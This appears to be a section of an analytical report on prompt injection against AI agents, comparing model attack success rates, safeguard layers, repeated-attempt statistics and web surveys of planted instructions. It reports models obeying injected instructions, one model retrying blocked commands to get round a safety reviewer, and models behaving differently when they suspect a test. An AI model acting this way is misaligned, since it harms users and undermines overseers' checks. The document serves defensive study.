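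| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browser (129 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 failed about as often as Opus 5 in the first two settings and eight times as often in the third. The attackers differed too, so the table does not show how much of the change is due to the browser. But an operator who had seen only the coding results would have had no reason to expect Mythos 5 to fail nearly a third of the time on web pages.

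An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, differed just as sharply in its resistance to attacks between coding and graphical interfaces. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on it failed every time in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt in a graphical one succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The effect of reasoning also depended on the setting. With reasoning turned on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

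OpenAI's models resist attacks from users better than attacks hidden in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures from attacks made directly through chat and more from attacks made through tools. GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern, though both rates are now very low, at 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests.

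Models can follow injected instructions much more often when the instructions come from an unfamiliar source. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task with a simulated message board, where messages encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's rate was far above the 3.1% it scored for single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to draw out this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of ordinary risk.

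### Two layers around the model

Anthropic repeated the browser test with its strongest safeguards, which it calls auto mode. Auto mode adds a probe that scans what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. It also adds a separate classifier that checks the action the model is about to take, and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

Suppose a courier's note contains an instruction for the kitchen shop's assistant to email the customer list to an outside address. The attack works only if the probe misses the note, the model obeys the instruction, and the classifier fails to block the email.

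| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% of attempts, 71 scenarios | No successes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

The safeguards were the main reason no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Each model faced 1,290 attempts. About 406 worked on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and one worked with auto mode on. If auto mode lets through one in 406 otherwise successful attacks, then of the roughly 48 that worked on Opus 5 without safeguards, an average of 0.12 would get through. Zero was therefore the likely result. Mythos 5 also scored zero with safeguards, even though almost a third of the attempts worked on it without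 them.

Nor does a zero in a test mean that the true rate is zero. If an attack succeeds in none of n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. For 1,290 attempts this gives 0.23%. Ten attempts on one scenario resemble each other, however, so it is safer to count scenarios, which gives 3 / 129, or 2.3%.

Probes alone were much less effective than the two layers together. In computer use, they lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance. They were more effective in coding, where they lowered the rate for Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. Anthropic gives no result for the classifier alone.

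Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently, because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. The design is sensible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that the failures are independent. Harmful actions are hardest for the classifier to catch when they look ordinary. Paying a real-looking invoice from the wrong supplier, for example, is harder to recognise as dangerous than sending the customer list to a stranger. Like the filters discussed earlier, the extra layers can also block legitimate work.

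OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable second layer, in which a separate model reviews certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. This helps only if the agent doesn't get round the block. In a test at maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 5% of runs, usually by trying a similar command again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test did not involve injected instructions, but an agent that had adopted an attacker's goal might be just as persistent.

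### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate for one attempt offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. The clearest figures come from Gray Swan's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, which used what Gray Swan considered very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares them with values from the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, using p = 0.047.

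| Attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate is lower because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Imagine that a share a of the scenarios is vulnerable, with a chance p of success on each attempt, and that the rest never break. The success rate after k attempts is then

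a × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ].

With a = 63% and p = 7.5%, this gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured figures. Other explanations would fit three numbers equally well. For instance, the remaining 37% of scenarios might break on the thousandth attempt. But the simple version shows how an average can mislead. A 4.7% success rate may mean that a persistent attacker is almost certain to succeed in most scenarios and poses almost no risk in the others, rather than that the risk is small everywhere.

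The computer-use test of Opus 5 provides more direct evidence of this. The 0.54% attack success rate corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario 7.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

The July results from the Gray Swan benchmark also fall below the independent prediction, though less dramatically after only 15 attempts.

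| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

An operator would learn more from a list of the scenarios in which attacks succeeded than from the average across all scenarios. If the kitchen shop finds that attacks succeed only when its assistant reads scanned invoices, it can send the invoices to a person and let the assistant handle everything else. Persistent attackers benefit from the same knowledge because they can stop wasting attempts on scenarios where attacks fail.

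Safeguards may only slow down an attacker who can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a success rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test probably used 14 scenarios, the same number as the July test in which Opus 5 failed in only one. Claude Opus has improved greatly since February, even if the attacks were not identical.

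An attacker also gets another attempt each time an agent reads a planted web page. If 10,000 agents read an instruction that works 0.2% of the time, it succeeds 20 times on average. But 10,000 readings of one page are much like 10,000 attempts on one scenario, so most planted pages would probably achieve nothing and a few would work repeatedly.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks chosen before the newest models existed, so a model that resists all of them can still be vulnerable to a new one. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 system card that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that stronger attacks adapted to each defence got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

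Fixed test sets also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic dropped an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. OpenAI responded by training GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks, and uses it to train and test its other models.

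A model trained and tested against the same attacker could look stronger than it is. On OpenAI's indirect attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. On the external Gray Swan benchmark, the improvement was only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, but converting the Gray Swan figures to single attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, still gives an improvement of only about three and a half times. Astra is clearly more resistant than Sol, and the Gray Swan benchmark is probably the better guide to how much.

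The main reply to this objection is to let the attacker adapt, as Anthropic did with Shade. Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts. Real attackers seldom know the details of their target product, and each failed attempt risks exposing them.

The coding test was less adaptive than the computer use test, however. Shade trained directly on the computer use test scenarios, but for coding it trained against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacker on the new ones. The coding figures for Opus 5 therefore partly measure whether attacks carry over from older models. If Opus 4.8 was one of those older models, the drop from 7.03% to 0.56% also overstates the improvement. Even so, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, and in 4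 with probes on.

Anthropic had also offered rewards to outsiders who attacked its earlier models directly. It was still preparing this programme for Opus 5 when it published the system card.

### Developers and vendors as testers

AI companies publish most of these results about their own products, and each company chooses which tests to report. Anthropic stands to gain from a benchmark on which its models take the top four places, but outsiders, including two government institutes, built that benchmark. Anthropic also published unfavourable results, such as the 29.7% for Mythos 5.

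PromptArmor sells security services and does not make models, so it gains if AI agents look dangerous, which is the opposite of Anthropic's interest. It advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider.

Opus 5 was much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests, but the difference was tenfold on the Gray Swan benchmark and a little over threefold on PromptArmor's. The absolute rates for Opus 5 were also very different, at 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark and 10.0% with k = 5 on PromptArmor's. Neither figure is wrong, because PromptArmor used different attacks in longer business tasks. A company that wants to know its own risk would have to test its own product.

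### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses how often models suspected this in Anthropic's automated audits of general behaviour. Reviewers using tools that read the model's internal states found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a real choice, in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

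Those audits did not test injection, where the problem may be smaller. A model often recognizes an injection test by the planted instruction, which a real attack would also contain. A model that ignores a strange instruction in an email because it looks like part of a test will probably ignore an attacker's instruction for the same reason.

Artificial surroundings are more worrying because they can change how the model behaves. A model might recognize that an inbox with only six messages, all from invented companies, is a test and act more carefully than it would in a real one, making the measured attack success rate too low. The rate could also be too high if the model obeys injected instructions because it treats the inbox as fake and obeying as harmless. Testers could estimate the effect by planting the same attacks in artificial scenarios and in copies of real work sessions, then comparing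 the results.

### Whether the problem can ever be solved

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same conclusion from how the models are built.

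The 2026 results are consistent with this view. The attack success rate fell sharply, but that does not guarantee that future attacks will fail, because nobody can list every text that might get past a model, a probe and a classifier. Opus 5 with auto mode passed a test with 129 scenarios, but skilled attackers will not limit themselves to those scenarios.

But a product can be safe enough without a guarantee. What matters to an operator is roughly

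expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × damage per success.

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 planted instructions a year, and each has a 0.23% chance of working, the highest success rate per attempt consistent with Anthropic's result of zero successes. The shop should expect two or three successes a year. If the worst an attacker can get is a £50 refund, the shop loses about £115 a year and can accept that. If one success exposes every customer's address, the same rate is unacceptable. The operator has the most control over the third factor, the harm from each success, through limits in outside software such as the £50 cap on refunds.

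Schneier's statement is therefore still true if "secure" means secure against every attack, but it poorly describes how current products perform. In the July browser test, an attacker who succeeded on 31.5% of attempts against an unprotected Opus 4.8 would almost never have succeeded against the same model in auto mode.

### No comparable figure for degradation

The Opus 5 system card lists no evaluation that measures how much planted text lowers a model's accuracy, slows it down or stops it from finishing its work. The injection section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has no such figure either. OpenAI says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but does not report in that section how many tasks Astra completes under attack.

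A low attack success rate can hide degraded performance, as it does for a model that refuses everything. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an agent that spots the planted instruction and abandons the user's task counts as having resisted the attack, although the user gets nothing. So does an agent that doesn't follow the instruction but writes a worse report.

The benchmark would also miss some forms of control. A supplier could get the shop's assistant to quote a false return period without it leaking data, destroying anything or making a payment, and auto mode's classifier would have no dangerous action to block. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, injections aimed at the accuracy or completeness of an answer worked more often than those aimed at unauthorised actions, so the attacks the benchmark leaves out may be easier to carry out than those it measures.

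An attacker who only wants to stop the agent could also trigger the probe on purpose, as others have done with safety filters. The assistant might then stop using an honest supplier's page, as the attacker intended, but the test would record this as a blocked attack.

Laboratories could measure the change in utility with the scenarios they already have. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks on clean pages. With attacks planted in those pages, it takes no harmful action but completes only 60. Its attack success rate is zero, and its change in utility is −30 percentage points.

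## Instructions planted on live websites

Benchmarks of prompt injection use attacks that skilled people wrote to cause serious harm. On the live web, however, site owners write most of the instructions that AI systems come across, and many only try to make the model produce rubbish. Three surveys published in 2026 searched for planted instructions, and none confirmed a successful attack on a deployed system.

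### How the surveys collected pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the fullest counts. They used a program to search about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) and found 27,860 matches. Reviewers removed more than half of these because they came from harmless text, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

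The researchers then added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They searched for the phrases directly, so these additions show what people plant but not how common the practice is.

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages. A program matched known phrases, Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. In April 2026 Google published categories and examples, but no counts or shares. The only change over time it reported was a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. That rise is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because an increase from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, and a single new site can add hundreds of pages.

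*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on data that the company's systems collect about web pages. It doesn't give the number of pages searched or the number found to contain planted instructions. Unit 42 classified each instruction by its apparent purpose and ranked the purposes by how much harm the instructions would do if they worked.

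### What the instructions ask for

The table compares the two surveys that published shares, though their categories match only roughly. Khodayari and colleagues could give one instruction several labels, so their column adds up to more than 100%.

| What the text tries to do | Khodayari and colleagues (15,387 instructions) | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the output useless | 55.0% | 28.6% |
| Stop AI systems from using the content | 26.6% | 8.1% |
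| Make an AI system reveal itself | 20.1% | No separate figure |
| Promote a site, product or person | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Run destructive commands | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| Get banned content past a moderator | No separate figure | 9.5% |
| Cause a payment | No separate figure | 6.2% |
| Extract secrets | 0.1% | No separate figure |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 17.1% | No separate figure |

Useless output, the largest category in both surveys, is a clear case of degradation. Keeping AI systems away from a site is also degradation from the user's point of view. Unit 42 notes that some sites try to keep them away by triggering the assistant's safety filters, as researchers have done in the laboratory.

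Attempts to control the model are rarer or milder. They include promotion and requests that any AI reader include a certain word in its reply, though such requests do little damage. Only 13 of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to extract secrets.

Google likewise found mostly individual site authors experimenting or playing pranks, such as telling AI readers to change their tone. Some of the instructions were helpful, such as a request that AI summaries add relevant context. Unit 42's report opens with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

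The number of instructions overstates how many people plant them. In the Khodayari data, one template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined collection. Nearly all copies are probably in an HTTP header, information that a server sends with the page but browsers don't display. Such a uniform pattern looks more like a shared software setting than 1,018 separate decisions.

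The gap between the surveys on destructive commands (1.0% and 14.2%) may come from how they collected pages, since a security company's telemetry probably leans towards suspicious sites. The "destructive" label also describes the text rather than the author's motive. In one case that Unit 42 rated critical, the page told AI readers to stop scraping (copying the site's content automatically) and included commands to erase and crash the reader's computer, apparently to keep scrapers out. Google considered a similar command unlikely to work.

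All these results depend on searching for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found try to replace the model's task outright, but they searched largely for phrases that do this, so they would mostly find instructions of that kind. Their search would miss a page that misleads a model with ordinary prose, like the documents that made answers evasive in laboratory tests.

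### From planted text to a successful attack

A planted instruction does nothing until an AI system fetches the page. The system's software then has to pass the relevant part of the page to the model, and the model has to follow the instruction. If the instruction is to take an action, the system also needs a tool that can carry it out, and the action must not be blocked by a safeguard. The surveys can detect the planted text, but not whether these later steps happen.

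Suppose 10,000 AI systems visit a page with hidden text demanding a payment. If the software passes that text to the model in half of the visits, and the model obeys it 1.6% of the time, the model will try to comply 80 times. If only one system in ten can make payments, there will be 8 payments at most. Under the same assumptions, an instruction to write nonsense would spoil 80 replies, because writing nonsense doesn't require a tool.

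The 1.6% rate comes from a test by Khodayari and colleagues. They took 100 different planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of those runs.

| Format of the page | Instruction followed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
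| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open-weight models obeyed most often, in 4.2% of all runs and 8.0% of plain-text runs. Closed models obeyed in 0.6%. The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes signs that the instruction was hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because the longer formats also caused many models to fail before they could obey anything. Page length caused those failures, so they are not evidence that the planted text works.

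The test may also understate how often a model obeys an instruction it reads, because some runs may have used a version of the page that no longer contained the instruction. About half of the planted instructions in the whole collection are in HTTP headers, which only one of the four formats, the complete server response, includes. Extracting plain text normally removes comments in the code too.

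Closed models pointed out the planted instruction in about a quarter of their runs, and small models in about a twentieth. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The test covered summaries, not agents with tools. Like the injection benchmarks, it didn't record whether planted text made answers vaguer or less accurate.

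The surveys can establish little about whether planted instructions work, even in their most elaborate case. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported that a scam page for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an automated advertisement checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed checker. It also found pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, but did not report any payment.

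Some attacks may have succeeded without being confirmed, because victims may not notice and the relevant logs belong to the companies that run the agents or process the payments. The surveys also miss a good deal of planted text. Common Crawl excludes most social media, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could show its instructions only to AI agents. The planted text that was found tends to stay up. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction at that time, so even a weak one has many chances to work.

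### Criminal use

The security company Forcepoint searched live sites for malicious instructions and published ten of them in April 2026. Some were meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal the keys that give programs access to online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment and another seemed designed to find out which AI systems would respond. In July, the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026).

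Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint argues that identical templates on several domains suggest organised tools. That is possible, but people also copy text from each other. In the larger survey by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of all instructions, including pranks and defensive instructions, and the researchers saw no evidence of coordination.

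The best evidence of organised tools comes from closed criminal forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on sale there in July 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. The invitations are perhaps the most worrying, because a calendar may add one automatically, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read it before the recipient accepts it. Buyers apparently want control, since all the samples Proofpoint shows try to steal data or passwords.

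Proofpoint's samples show that the tools exist, but not that they work. The company doubts that an agent would process one of the PDF files as intended, and it has not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) also describes the sellers as still experimenting. According to Proofpoint, criminals have little reason to change because deceiving people still works well enough.

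Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against prompt injection, so they benefit when customers worry about it. The report from Palo Alto's Unit 42 even lists the company's relevant products. This is a reason to be cautious about Unit 42's statement that attackers are actively weaponising the technique. Proofpoint's admission that it hasn't seen large-scale use is more convincing because it goes against the company's interest.

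### Planted text as a defence

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should not fetch. Visitors can ignore the file, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents don't consistently obey it. Some owners therefore write instructions to the model in the pages themselves. In the combined collection, 2,051 instructions are meant to assert copyright, 2,141 to protect personal information, and another 2,499 to get an AI reader to reveal itself. This last kind often appears in application forms, forums and sign-up pages, where an owner wants to know whether a person is writing.

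Other site owners try to waste the visitor's resources. Google documents a site with an instruction that lures AI readers to a separate page. A program that opens that page receives an endless stream of text, so it may waste computing power or give up with an error. Google did not measure whether this worked. A program with sensible limits on how long it waits and how much it downloads would lose little. The site's owner also has to pay for sending the text.

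The case for such measures is that the owner has few alternatives. Scrapers use the owner's server, may republish the content elsewhere, and can ignore requests in robots.txt. The instructions also rarely bother human visitors. About 87% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to visitors, although plain visible text was the most common form in Unit 42's data. An owner can put the instructions on a page that robots.txt tells every robot to avoid, so that only programs that ignore the rule read them.

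The main objection is that planted text can't be aimed at scrapers without also reaching assistants that are reading the page for one person. It may even have no effect on the scraper at the collection stage, because a program that collects pages to train a model later can store them without any model reading them. An assistant that summarises the page for a customer reads the text immediately.

The kitchen shop might try to stop a rival from copying its prices by hiding an instruction on its product pages for AI readers to output random numbers. If a customer then asks her assistant to compare toasters, the assistant could obey the instruction and give her nonsense, or notice it and warn her that the page looks malicious. The shop could lose a sale either way. The rival can still copy the prices with a program that doesn't use a language model.

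Unit 42's examples from real pages include an article about accessibility settings with a hidden instruction to print a single word five million times. Some people who would benefit from such an article may rely on an assistant to read it. In the summary test, small models followed planted text about seven times as often as closed ones, so the harm would fall mostly on people who use cheap models or models they run at home, rather than on customers of the largest AI companies.

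An owner might answer that these assistants are unwanted too, since a reader who gets a summary elsewhere never sees the site's advertisements. That is a fair reason to refuse an assistant access, but the owner could do so openly by blocking it at the server, at least when it identifies itself. A command to delete files is much harder to justify, because if it worked, it could destroy the files of a user who had no idea that the owner objected. A trap on a page disallowed in robots.txt is easier to defend.

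Khodayari and colleagues take neither side. They argue that the web needs an enforceable, machine-readable way for sites to state what AI systems may do with their content, and they question whether the current robots.txt standard is enough.
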